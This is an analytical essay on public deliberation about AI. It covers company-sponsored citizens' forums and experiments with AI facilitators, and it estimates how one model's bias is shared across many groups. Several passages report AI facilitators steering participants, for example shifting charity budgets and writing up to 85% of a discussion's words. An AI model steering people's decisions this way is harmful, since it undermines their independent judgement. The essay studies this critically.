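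OpenAI more firmly refused participants who wanted tailored political messages. Its *Political campaigning restrictions* prohibits individualized or segmented campaign messages for distribution, even if a human reviews them first. The refusal can be defended, because a participant who sees one helpful letter to a voter has no reason to think about a million of them, and OpenAI admits that its study asked people to judge examples in isolation. This is a good argument for deliberation, in which an expert could have raised the danger of mass distribution and participants could have discussed whether the benefit was worth it. Instead, OpenAI raised that danger itself after the public had answered.

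Many participants were more permissive than the company on both the declined and the postponed proposal. The case therefore does not show whether a company would ignore demands for stricter rules, which is what critics of developer sponsorship usually fear.

Changing the Spec also does not guarantee that the models will behave differently, because the document describes intended behaviour. In its February post, OpenAI reported that its models followed the Spec much better than they had the previous May but still had considerable room to improve. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not show participants the final proposals. They could only read the announcement, whereas Irish assembly members could object to a ballot's wording before the vote.

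### Processes with more than one sponsor or author

Tech Policy Press reports that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI, instead gathered 1,000 people to draft a constitution, or set of principles, for AI. People who draft principles can raise subjects that the company did not think of, which they could not do by ranking OpenAI's four answers. But somebody still has to combine their contributions into one text, and that person has the same opportunities for influence as an organizer who merges the notes from an assembly's tables.

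Several companies shared the sponsor's role in the November 2025 forum. Stanford first convened Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal, with the Collective Intelligence Project as adviser, according to *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, an announcement by Stanford CDDRL, the university centre that houses Fishkin's lab. Stanford FSI's *DoorDash and Microsoft join Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum on Future of AI Agents* reports that two more companies joined. The 503 participants came from India and the United States and used the same Stanford platform as in Meta's earlier forums.

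With six sponsors, no single company can easily drop a question because it is awkward for its own product. Competitors can check one another's particular interests, much as the interested parties on the Texas utilities' committees did. But all six had an interest in AI agents finding customers, so none had a reason to argue against agents altogether. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives the guiding questions as how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. There was no matching question about where users see the most harm, although answers to the first question could include harms.

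The Collective Intelligence Project advised the forum, and the project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes developing a round of its own international survey in close partnership with the forum. The organization had also been Anthropic's partner. A few organizers therefore recur across these processes, as they did in the Texas polls. Their experience makes the events better run, but a habit shared by two or three teams could affect most of what companies learn about the public's views.

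### Arguments for and against developer sponsorship

The developers' best argument is that they can act on the result. OpenAI could rewrite its political guidelines without a law, whereas the French convention's proposals had to pass through ministries and parliament, where most were changed or dropped. A company can also act quickly, which matters for a product that changes every few months.

Developers also know things that a public body would struggle to find out, such as whether a model can reliably tell what a user intends. OpenAI's reviewers used this kind of knowledge when they weighed the proposals. Such knowledge is a reason to include developers among the expert witnesses, but a weaker reason to let them choose the questions, because outsiders can't check a claim that something is impractical if only the company can test it.

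The third argument is that few others would pay for events of this size. Meta's metaverse forum covered 32 countries and 19 languages. *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists the lab's work on AI, and all the deliberations there are company forums except a poll in Taiwan about using AI to improve the integrity of information. The list covers only one lab, so it is weak evidence of what governments have done elsewhere. Still, if the companies stopped, much of the evidence on what informed citizens want from chatbots would not be replaced soon.

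Public results are a further benefit. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Meta's governance director, Broxmeyer (2024), presents publication as a way for other companies, researchers and governments to use what participants said. This has happened to some extent, since Goyal and colleagues have studied Meta's data, and OpenAI released its participants' answers for others to analyse. Publishing unwelcome figures also makes it harder for a sponsor to claim that the public agreed with it.

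Critics can answer that a company can publish everything and still ask narrow questions. Meta's participants considered how humanlike a chatbot should be and what it should remember. These design questions leave out whether the company should offer companions to lonely people at all, and who should be liable if one does harm. Participants could reject individual proposals, but rejecting all of them would not have counted as a recommendation to stop. OpenAI's prompts raise a similar problem, and the company says its choice of prompts shaped the feedback.

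The sponsors also have no duty to respond. Meta promises periodic updates on the impact of each forum, but it has set no deadline and has no obligation to answer each result. Rose, speaking for Meta, told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment to democratic input is "very real". That may be sincere, but Meta faces no requirement like those placed on the Dutch cabinet, which had six months to reply to its climate assembly, or the Texas utilities, which had to report to a regulator that could reject their plans. OpenAI did give reasons for what it declined, which is more than many governments do, but it did so voluntarily and could stop.

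The most serious objection is that companies gain legitimacy while committing to little. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* argues that democratic input becomes more essential as AI companies grow more powerful, because it helps to hold them accountable. Input alone can't do that if the company is free to ignore it. OpenAI names greater legitimacy as a key goal of its work and accepts that a largely automated process may not provide enough of it. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* nevertheless cites collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. A survey of 1,000 people whose proposals went to an internal review is weak support for that claim.

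How easily a sponsor gains legitimacy from a deliberation depends on what it gives up in return. Mute assist was a safety feature that Meta already had reason to want, and OpenAI's new wording on political content confirmed a rule it already had. Neither company has pointed to a profitable feature that it removed because informed citizens asked it to.

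## Experiments with AI and automated facilitators

The automated moderator in Meta's forums managed only turns, time and agenda, and added no arguments or summaries. An AI facilitator is a language model that writes contributions to a discussion, such as questions, summaries or draft statements. People often call both "AI moderation", but an AI facilitator can influence a group in many more ways. Besides cutting a speaker off or moving on too early, as an automated moderator can, it can rewrite Amira's objection to the driving charge as a condition for accepting it.

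### The same weekend with and without human moderators

The best test of an automated moderator is the Finnish Citizens' Parliament, a deliberative poll of 671 people. In *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues randomly assigned participants to meet in person with human moderators, on Zoom with human moderators, or on an online platform with an automated one. Everyone had the same briefing materials, could question experts, and discussed four citizens' initiatives, two on drugs and two on fuel prices, in groups of about ten.

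Sitra, a Finnish public fund that helped organize the event, reports that opinions moved the same way in all three settings. Support rose for legalizing cannabis and for permitting drug use on an experimental basis, and fell for easing the fuel tax and for lifting the excise duty on diesel. *The Influence of Deliberative Mini-Public Participation on the Development of Civic Virtues*, a later study of the same event by Backström, Grönlund and colleagues, describes the changes in opinion, the fall in polarization and the gains in knowledge as similar across the settings.

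"Similar" leaves room for a modest difference. With about 224 people in each setting and evenly divided opinion, the margin of error for a difference in support between two settings is:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 / 224) ≈ 9 percentage points

If members of the same group resemble one another slightly (a correlation of 0.1), the margin grows to about 13 points. Adjusting for each person's initial opinion would shrink the margin again. Even so, the experiment could miss an effect the size of a trained human facilitator's, which ranges from 0 to 4 points. The automated groups also used a different platform from the Zoom groups, so an effect of the software could have cancelled out an effect of the moderator.

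In this experiment, replacing human moderators with software made no large difference to how opinions changed. Lindell and colleagues had predicted that opinions would on average become more progressive. Because every participant had the same booklet, experts and questions, the comparison can't show whether such a shift comes from better information or from a slant in the material.

Other evidence on Stanford's platform also leaves open whether the software influences participants. In 2021, 962 Americans used it to discuss climate and energy policy. Their answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always toward more climate action, while those of a control group that did not deliberate hardly changed. No group had a human moderator for comparison, so the study cannot show whether the software contributed to the shift. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026)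 cites a 2023 study in which participants rated discussions on the platform as highly as discussions with human moderators, for example on whether the group considered opposing arguments. Such ratings show that people found the software acceptable, but they don't measure whether it influenced them.

### A charity budget with an AI facilitator

The most detailed experiment on AI facilitators comes from Google DeepMind. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people, in groups of three, divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. Each group went through three rounds, with three different charities in each. In each round, members privately divided a budget, discussed it by text for five minutes, and privately divided it again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the final payout.

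The first experiment, with 204 people, compared three models given the same simple instructions: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini and compared two facilitation strategies against having no facilitator. In one strategy, the AI summarized the discussion. In the other, it checked the discussion against a list of common failures, such as agreeing too early or giving no reasons, and stepped in when it detected one.

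Neither strategy significantly increased agreement. There was little room for improvement, because half the groups scored at least 91 out of 100 for agreement after their first discussion. Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, and many said that it made sure everyone was heard. The transcripts don't support this. The three members' shares of the messages were about as unequal with a facilitator as without one, and people wrote slightly fewer messages when the model was present. The models also wrote a great deal themselves:

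| Facilitator | Words by the three people | Words by the model | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 134 | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini, followed a list of failures | 132 | 120 | 48% |
| Gemini, summarized | 128 | 186 | 59% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, simple instructions | 122 | 226 | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, simple instructions | 116 | 539 | 82% |
| GPT-5 mini, simple instructions | 100 | 579 | 85% |

In the first experiment, participants preferred the two models that wrote the most. A company that chose its facilitator by user ratings would therefore have picked one that wrote more than 80% of the words.

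The facilitators also changed how groups divided the money. Compared with having no facilitator, groups gave the Global Fund for Women an average of 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the version that looked for failures, and 3.8 points less with the one that summarized. The average charity in a round gets a third of the budget, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of a typical share. Parisi and colleagues attribute such shifts mainly to summaries. When one member suggested an unusual split, the model often repeated the figures, which gave the others a number to start from. But if the model repeated high and low suggestions equally often, the effects would roughly cancel out over many groups. To lower one charity's average, the model must have repeated low figures for it more often, or members must have suggested more of them.

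Parisi and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, because they designed the experiment to measure agreement. Nine charities and two strategies give 18 comparisons, and some would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. The reported probability of a chance result is below 0.001, which is strong enough to survive a correction for 18 comparisons. But it depends on how the test counted people. Suppose that it treated the three members of a group as independent, although their final answers had a correlation of 0.9. The same correction as for the Yale experiment then gives:

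design effect = 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.9 = 2.8, and √2.8 ≈ 1.67

A t-value of 3.3, roughly the minimum for a probability below 0.001, would fall to about 2.0, which is just significant at the 5% level for a single comparison but not after correcting for 18 comparisons. The steering is therefore plausible, especially because both strategies lowered the same charity's share, but another experiment should test it directly.

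Parisi and colleagues also write that participants reported greater trust when the facilitators steered them, but none of the survey questions they list is about trust. The closest ones were about whether people felt heard and whether the group worked well together, and answers to both averaged 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either strategy. People did prefer a facilitator that may have influenced what they did with their money, which is worrying even without evidence of greater trust.

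The setting was also unlike a mini-public. Five minutes leaves little time to challenge a summary, and rewarding groups with influence for agreeing encourages members to settle on whatever figure is in front of them. The experiment had no human facilitator for comparison, and a person who recapped the discussion might have repeated the same unusual suggestions.

### Equal amounts of change and different directions

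In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) used AI only before the group discussion. They randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to spend seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons and how an opponent might think, to write answers to similar questions alone, or to watch an unrelated video. Participants then discussed a policy, such as live facial recognition by the police, in groups of three.

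Discussions in groups that had used the chatbot scored slightly to moderately higher on a measure of justification, respect and effort to find agreement. The same language model ran the chatbot and gave the scores, so the scores might be biased towards the kind of reasoning the chatbot encouraged. The researchers checked them against a second model's scores and human reviews of a sample of 108 messages.

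The table shows how far people's opinions moved on a seven-point scale.

| | Chatbot | Writing alone | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discussion | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| From start to finish | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The chatbot made people change their minds earlier but not more. Li and colleagues take the equal totals as a sign that it did not systematically steer them. That doesn't follow, because the totals measure the size of each change and ignore its direction:

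average size = average of |opinion after − opinion before|

average direction = average of (opinion after − opinion before)

Invented figures for two conditions with 100 people each show the difference. Everyone who changes moves by one point.

| | Moved toward the policy | Moved against it | Average size | Average direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | 38 | 38 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Condition B | 76 | 0 | 0.76 | +0.76 |

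Comparing only the average size of opinion changes would not show whether the facilitator in condition B had persuaded participants towards one side. Li and colleagues also report that the direction of change did not differ between their conditions. On facial recognition and on work requirements for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, average opinion moved against the policy by about a third of a point.

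However, each condition had only about 125 people per policy. If I assume that individual changes have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the margin of error for a difference in direction is about 0.3 points, so the chatbot could have nearly doubled the movement on one policy without the experiment detecting it. The short text that everybody read about the policy may also have caused the movement.

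Another way to judge the direction of a model's influence is to compare it with the effect of deliberation. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared how Americans' opinions changed after talking with a language model with how opinions changed in deliberative polls, and found that the two were positively related. Unlike the polls, the conversations did not reduce polarization. This test would favour a model that shared any lean in the polls' briefing materials, and *DeliberationBench* acknowledges that the experts who choose those materials can't do so from a neutral standpoint.

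### Statements that a model drafts

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which the company introduced in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes a group's conclusion for it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) puts the usual group at about five people, who never talk to one another and spend about twenty minutes on a question. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) explains how the system chooses a text:

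1. Each member writes an opinion.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the 16, and a voting rule picks the winner from these predicted rankings.
4. The system repeats this until it has four winners, and the members rank those four.
5. Members criticize the winning statement, the system revises it, and they choose a final version.

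Four rounds of 16 produce 64 drafts, and predicted votes eliminate 60 of them before members see any. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the system infers people's preferences instead of asking for them. If its predictions were less accurate for people with unusual opinions, the statement they would have liked best could be eliminated at this stage. The Irish assembly's secretariat had similar power when it grouped suggestions for the ballot, but members could see what it had left out and ask for it to be restored.

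The experiments took place in Britain in April and May 2023 and involved 5,734 people, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Participants rated the machine's statements above those of human mediators for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness, and their opinions converged more than in discussions without a mediator. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the machine's text, modestly above the 50% expected if participants had no preference. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

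None of these measures shows whether the machine favoured one side. Two statements can both be clear, fair in tone and acceptable to most of the group, even if one recommends a higher minimum wage "if small firms get help" and the other recommends a freeze "until small firms recover". To measure influence, researchers would have to run the system several times on the same opinions and see whether groups reached different conclusions.

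Critics also object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's (2025) argument that Habermas himself did not think discussion should aim at consensus, so a system that searches for the most widely acceptable text may undermine the kind of exchange he valued. Supporters reply that people stay in charge. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) describes AI as scaffolding for participants who write the arguments and reach the conclusions themselves. Participants in the charity experiment also made their final decisions themselves, in private, but those decisions still seem to have shifted.

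### Tasks with a correct answer

Some experiments give groups a problem with a correct answer, so researchers can tell helpful influence from harmful influence. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) asked 281 groups of five to choose a host city for a sporting event. Each member had only some of the facts, and those facts favoured the second-best city. The best city stood out only if the group pooled enough facts. The researchers randomly gave groups no facilitator, a single message urging them to share information, an untrained human facilitator, or OpenAI's GPT-4o as facilitator.

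| | No facilitator | Message | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which everyone added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups whose shared facts favoured the best city | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Groups that chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

The AI facilitator got groups to share about three more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator. One likely reason is that it addressed a member by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. The extra facts didn't lead to clearly better decisions. The 8-point gap between groups with the AI and groups with no facilitator has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the AI may have helped a little, made no difference or done harm.

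*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) found that groups chose the correct candidate 56.5% of the time with each of two AI facilitators and 32.6% without one. Each condition had only 46 groups, so the 24-point difference has a margin of error of about 20 points. It is hard to say why the studies' results conflict, because the tasks differed and the models may have too.

An AI facilitator can evidently change which option a group picks, at least on some tasks. This is not a concern when the option is correct. But a question about a carbon tax has no established correct answer, so the same influence could help or harm either side.

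### People who would stay away

A facilitator can also affect the result by discouraging some people from attending. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 Germans in February 2025. Each respondent read descriptions of six deliberation tasks, such as summarizing arguments or checking facts, with three randomly attributed to AI and three to people. When a task was attributed to AI, respondents were less willing to take part, by 0.30 points (about 0.15 standard deviations), and expected the discussion to be worse, by 0.29 points (about 0.22 standard deviations).

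These effects were small, but they varied with people's views of AI. People who saw large benefits and few risks in AI treated the two versions about equally, while the others were put off by the AI version. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that this divide does not follow familiar divides in education or income, so the usual quotas would not correct it. A company that used an AI facilitator for a deliberation about its own models would risk losing some people sceptical of AI before the first session.

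Respondents only imagined a deliberation, and people who have used an AI facilitator often like it, as the charity experiment found. But people decide whether to accept an invitation before they have tried an AI facilitator.

A Finnish experiment in spring 2026 may show what happens to people who do attend. In *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, Jäske, Kulha and colleagues describe a design with about 400 university students. It separately varies whether students use AI to learn about the topic and whether AI combines their viewpoints, so it could show which use matters more. The abstract gives no results. The topic is AI in higher education, so students who found the tool useful might become more favourable to AI for that reason alone.

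### Comparison with human facilitators

The human baseline is the change in the share of people who support something, which is 0 to 4 points with a trained facilitator and about 20 points with one who takes sides. The AI experiments mostly measured other outcomes.

| Experiment | Comparison | What it measured | Main obstacle to comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish Citizens' Parliament | Human moderators | Opinions | Margin of error larger than the human effect |
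| Charity budget | No facilitator | Shares of a budget | Different unit, and no human facilitator |
| Reflection chatbot | Writing alone or a video | Opinions | The AI acted before the discussion |
| Habermas Machine | Statements by people | Preference for a text | No measure of direction |
| Host city | Untrained human, message or nobody | Correct decisions | No political opinions |

The 5.5-point shift in the charity experiment looks close to the range for a good human facilitator, but the units differ. Standard deviations allow a rough conversion. Each group saw every charity once, so about 225 people divided money for the Global Fund for Women under each condition. A difference with a t-value of at least 3.3 then corresponds to:

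3.3 × √(2 / 225) ≈ 0.3 standard deviations

That would be about 15 points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question, compared with an upper limit of about 4 for the trained facilitators in Tanzania.

I would not conclude that AI facilitators are four times as influential as human ones. The Tanzanian figure compares facilitators who held different views, while the charity figure compares having a facilitator with having none. The charity figure is also one of the largest of 18 differences, and the largest estimates in a set are usually too high. Participants probably had weaker opinions about unfamiliar charities than Tanzanians had about their country's gas, which would make them easier to sway.

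A direct comparison would randomly assign people to trained human facilitators or an AI facilitator, give everyone the same question and booklet, and record opinions before and after. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference in support, the study would need about 2,450 people in each condition if they all answered independently. With groups of ten and a within-group correlation of 0.1, it would need about 4,700 people, or roughly 470 groups, in each condition. Adjusting for each person's initial opinion would reduce the number, but the study would still have to train and pay facilitators for hundreds of groups.

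## Shared bias in one AI facilitator and in many human facilitators

When 40 people each lead a group, their biases partly cancel out in the combined result, but one model leading all 40 groups brings the same bias to each. How much this matters depends on how different human facilitators are from one another and how stable the model's bias is.

### What averaging removes

A facilitator's bias is the number of points by which she raises or lowers her group's support for a proposal, compared with the average of all facilitators whom informed people on opposing sides would accept as fair. Her bias changes from one question to the next, and its standard deviation, *s*, gives its typical size. The correlation between two facilitators' biases on the same questions, *r*, runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

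Each bias has a part that all the facilitators at an event share and a part that is the facilitator's own. The shared part has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of r × s², and the personal part has (1 − r) × s². With *F* facilitators leading equal numbers of groups, averaging shrinks only the personal part:

variance of the average bias = r × s² + (1 − r) × s² / F = s² × (1 + (F − 1) × r) / F

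*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) uses the same formula for teams of language models. The variance never falls below r × s², however large the team is.

Suppose *s* is 5 points for both people and models, slightly above the range for a trained human facilitator. The correlations in the table are also assumptions.

| Facilitators | Correlation | Typical bias left in the result |
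|---|---|---|
| 40 people | 0 | 0.8 points |
| 40 people | 0.1 | 1.75 points |
| 40 people | 0.3 | 2.8 points |
| 3 models | 0.6 | 4.3 points |
| 1 model | none | 5 points |

Even a small correlation between human facilitators' biases limits how much those biases cancel out. At a correlation of 0.1, even 400 facilitators would leave a bias of 1.6 points, hardly better than 40. A single AI model leaves a bias of 5 points whether it leads ten groups or ten thousand. Adding groups reduces the effect of chance, so the result looks more precise without getting closer to the right value.

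One model can still beat 40 people if its own bias is small enough:

model's typical bias < person's typical bias × √((1 + 39r) / 40)

If human facilitators' biases are independent, the model's bias must be under 0.8 points, about a sixth of a typical facilitator's. The limit is 1.75 points if their biases have a correlation of 0.1, and 2.8 points, a little over half a typical facilitator's bias, if the correlation is 0.3. A carefully tested model might stay within such a limit, but this would be hard to prove. An experiment would need about 12,800 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.75-point difference in support, even if they all answered independently.

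### Why one model's bias is hard to see

When an organizer assigns people to groups at random and several facilitators each lead several groups, the organizer can compare the facilitators' results. If one facilitator's groups end further above the others than chance would explain, the organizer can estimate her effect and subtract it. Random assignment made this kind of estimate possible in São Tomé. The comparison reveals only personal bias, because a bias that all the facilitators share shifts every group equally. With *s* at 5 and a correlation of 0.1, the shared bias that stays hidden is typically 1.6 points.

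When one model facilitates every group, comparing the groups can't reveal any of a 5-point lean. A final result of 58% support could be 53% plus the lean, or 58% with no lean. Forty similar results might look reassuring, but they would be as weak as evidence against bias as the eight similar Texas polls, each of which a utility had paid for.

Parisi and colleagues point out that holding the facilitator fixed removes variation between facilitators, which makes it easier to compare models and prompts. It also removes the contrast between facilitators that could reveal a bias affecting every group. They found the shifts in charity funding because every group in their second experiment also had one round without a facilitator.

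An experiment that compares only two versions of a facilitator can also miss an effect they share. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, the two AI conditions did equally well, and their advantage appeared only in comparison with groups that had no facilitator.

### How independent people are

Human facilitators at one event often have the same employer, attend the same training and follow the same guide. Many also have similar educations, like the law students who moderated RegulationRoom. If their training taught them to prefer agreement, for example, they would all share that preference.

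Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between facilitators' biases. The Tanzanian poll found no detectable differences between facilitators, which could mean that they had little bias or that they all had nearly the same one. The nearest figure comes from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, cites research that puts the correlation between the errors of people in a crowd at 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasters usually work separately, so facilitators who trained together could be more alike. At a correlation of 0.3, 40 facilitators are worth only about three independent ones:

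effective number = F / (1 + (F − 1) × r) = 40 / 12.7 ≈ 3.1

This weakens the case for human facilitators but doesn't overturn it, because three independent facilitators with a typical bias of 5 points are still better than one.

### How a model's bias changes

The assumption that a model brings one fixed lean to every group is also too simple. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) told a model which of two opinions each member of a group of AI agents supported, then asked it to choose one. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, two things explained the choice. One was the model's own bias, *h*, and the other was its tendency to follow the majority, *β*:

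chance of choosing opinion A = ½ × (1 + tanh(β × (m + h)))

Here *m* runs from −1, when everyone else supports B, to +1, when everyone supports A, and tanh is a function that flattens out at −1 and +1. With invented values of β = 2 and h = 0.2, the chance of choosing A is:

| Other members' opinions | Chance that the model chooses A |
|---|---|
| Three quarters support B | 23% |
| Evenly divided | 69% |
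| Three quarters support A | 94% |

If half the groups started on each side, the model would choose A about 59% of the time on average. Variation between groups would therefore hide some of the model's lean towards A without removing it. If most groups started on the same side, the model would also tend to reinforce that majority. The experiment used groups of AI agents, and a facilitator does not vote, so it shows only that a model's position can depend on the group it is in.

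A model's political stance can also depend on the prompt. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues under several prompting strategies and found a stable position in 118 of 216 combinations of model and issue, or 55%. Changing the language of the prompt had the largest effect. At a multilingual event, groups might therefore get facilitators with different political leanings, and the organizer could mistake the resulting differences for real disagreement between language communities.

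An organizer will normally use one model and one prompt throughout an event, so this variation doesn't cancel out the model's lean. It does make earlier tests less useful, because a company may replace the model between two weekends of an assembly, and a lean that testers measured in one version may be weaker, stronger or reversed in the next.

### How alike language models are

Using several models would help most if their biases were unrelated. Nobody has measured this for facilitators, but there is plenty of evidence from tasks with checkable answers that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In another test, 20 models rated how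 well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

Spiro asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events that had already been decided and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers to questions that require a rough numerical estimate for *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. The correlation was 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models.

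Correlations were lower on other tasks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models on questions about images. The lowest correlation comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of models that judge other models' answers. The last column of the table uses the variance formula to show what each correlation would imply for an event with three AI facilitators, if biases in facilitation were as similar as errors on these tasks.

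| Source | Task | Correlation between different models | Typical bias left by three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Judging answers | 0.24 | 3.5 points |
| Kohli | Classifying sentence pairs | 0.39 | 3.9 points |
| *Hidden Clones* | Questions about images | 0.53 | 4.1 points |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Rough estimates | 0.59 | 4.3 points |
| Kim and colleagues | Rating résumés | 0.65 | 4.4 points |
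| Spiro | Forecasting | 0.77 | 4.6 points |

Three fully independent models would leave 2.9 points. The forecasting figure is probably too high, because Spiro measured both models' errors against the same yes-or-no outcome. Two models that always answered "50%" would make identical errors, giving a correlation of 1 even if they shared no lean. The résumé figure has a similar problem, since any quirk in a human rating counts as an error for both models.

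Kohli's measure may make people look more independent than they are, because it took the correct answer to be whatever most of 100 annotators had chosen. A mistake that most people made would therefore have counted as correct. On this measure, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes on the main dataset, while the figures for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 across the three datasets.

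Newer models may be more alike. Kim and colleagues found higher correlations among more accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. Several of these studies used models that companies have since replaced, so they may understate how alike current models are.

### Similar opinions and similar summaries

Models also give similar answers to questions that have no correct answer. In the test on 24 political issues, all nine models leaned the same way on eight. If each model had leaned at random, that would have happened on about one issue in 256. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, consistently supported the Chinese government where the others mostly did not. De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of models had positively correlated biases, and that the correlations were strongest between models from the same family.

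However, similar opinions need not mean a shared bias. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten models a questionnaire on values and found correlations above 0.85 for nearly every pair, but the models' answers also correlated at 0.91 with the average answers of 47 people. The models may have learned an order of priorities that most people share. Their stated values also correlated only weakly (0.32) with their choices in realistic dilemmas, so a questionnaire may reveal little about how a model will summarize a discussion.

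*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five models and found that they agreed on most moral verdicts but often split on dilemmas that philosophers also dispute. In those cases, an average of 5.4 of the 10 possible pairs of models agreed, which implies a four-to-one split about 70% of the time and a three-to-two split otherwise. The study defined these cases by the models' disagreement, so some division was inevitable. Still, mini-publics mostly deal with contested questions, where mixing models may help more than the error correlations suggest.

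Deciding what is important is the task closest to a summarizing facilitator's work. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the sentences that 18 models ranked as most important in 120 web documents with those that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. In a typical document of 70 sentences, where each reader or model chose 14, two readers had about 4 in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which come from rival companies, had almost 9 in common.

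Much of that overlap reflects the position and length of the sentences. After allowing for both, the typical pair of models still agreed 2.3 times as much as two readers did. The models had an instruction and the readers had none, which may explain some of the difference. Cutting the models' lists in the same way as the readers' still left half the gap. Replacing one model with another might therefore leave the same minority points out of a summary.

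*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such comparisons. It re-examines a claim that models converge on the same creative answers and finds that the original test made convergence easy to find, because answers to the same prompt look alike even when their ideas differ. It also shows that changing the prompt reliably increases variety, but it does not settle whether models are unusually uniform.

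### Four remedies

An organizer with 40 groups can reduce a model's bias or make it visible in several ways. The table keeps the 5-point assumption. It also assumes that one model's biases under different wordings have a correlation of 0.9, that groups without a facilitator have no bias, and that human facilitators' biases are unrelated to the model's.

| Design | Typical bias left | What the organizer can detect |
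|---|---|---|
| One model in every group | 5 points | Nothing |
| One model, four wordings of the prompt | 4.8 points | Effects of the wording |
| Three models | 4.3 points | Differences between the models |
| One model in 30 groups, people in 10 | 3.8 points | Leans that people do not share |
| One model in 20 groups, no facilitator in 20 | 2.5 points | The whole effect of the model |

Mixing models from different companies removes some of the bias peculiar to each, but not the bias they share, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, it was correct 91% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate but independent models would almost never have been wrong together. The first five models provided 90% of the panel's independence, so adding many more would make little difference.

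Mixing models can also increase bias if one model is better than the others. Suppose one model has a typical bias of 2 points and two others have 5, with correlations of 0.6 between their biases. Using all three leaves a typical bias of about 3.5 points, so the organizer would do better using only the best model, if she knew which one it was. Similarly, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that teams mixing five models of similar accuracy made errors 6.6% smaller than those of single-model teams, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

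Varying the prompt removes the effects of a particular wording but leaves most of what the model learned in training. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe reworded their instruction, GPT-5.4's agreement with itself was 91% as high as under identical wording. Giving it a different goal, to predict what readers would highlight, cut this to 39%, though part of the drop may be because the model became worse at the task. Parisi and colleagues' two strategies gave the model quite different jobs, but both lowered the same charity's share, so using each strategy in half the groups would still have lowered it by about 4.7 points.

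Making the output more random helps even less. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, raising the temperature, which controls randomness, changed a team's error by about 1% at most. Letting the models discuss their answers reduced their disagreement by 93% but did not reduce the error they shared. The researchers could use questions with known answers to remove a model's average bias, but not its errors on particular questions. An organizer who discovers that a model generally leans left therefore still can't tell how it leans on a particular issue, such as a road charge.

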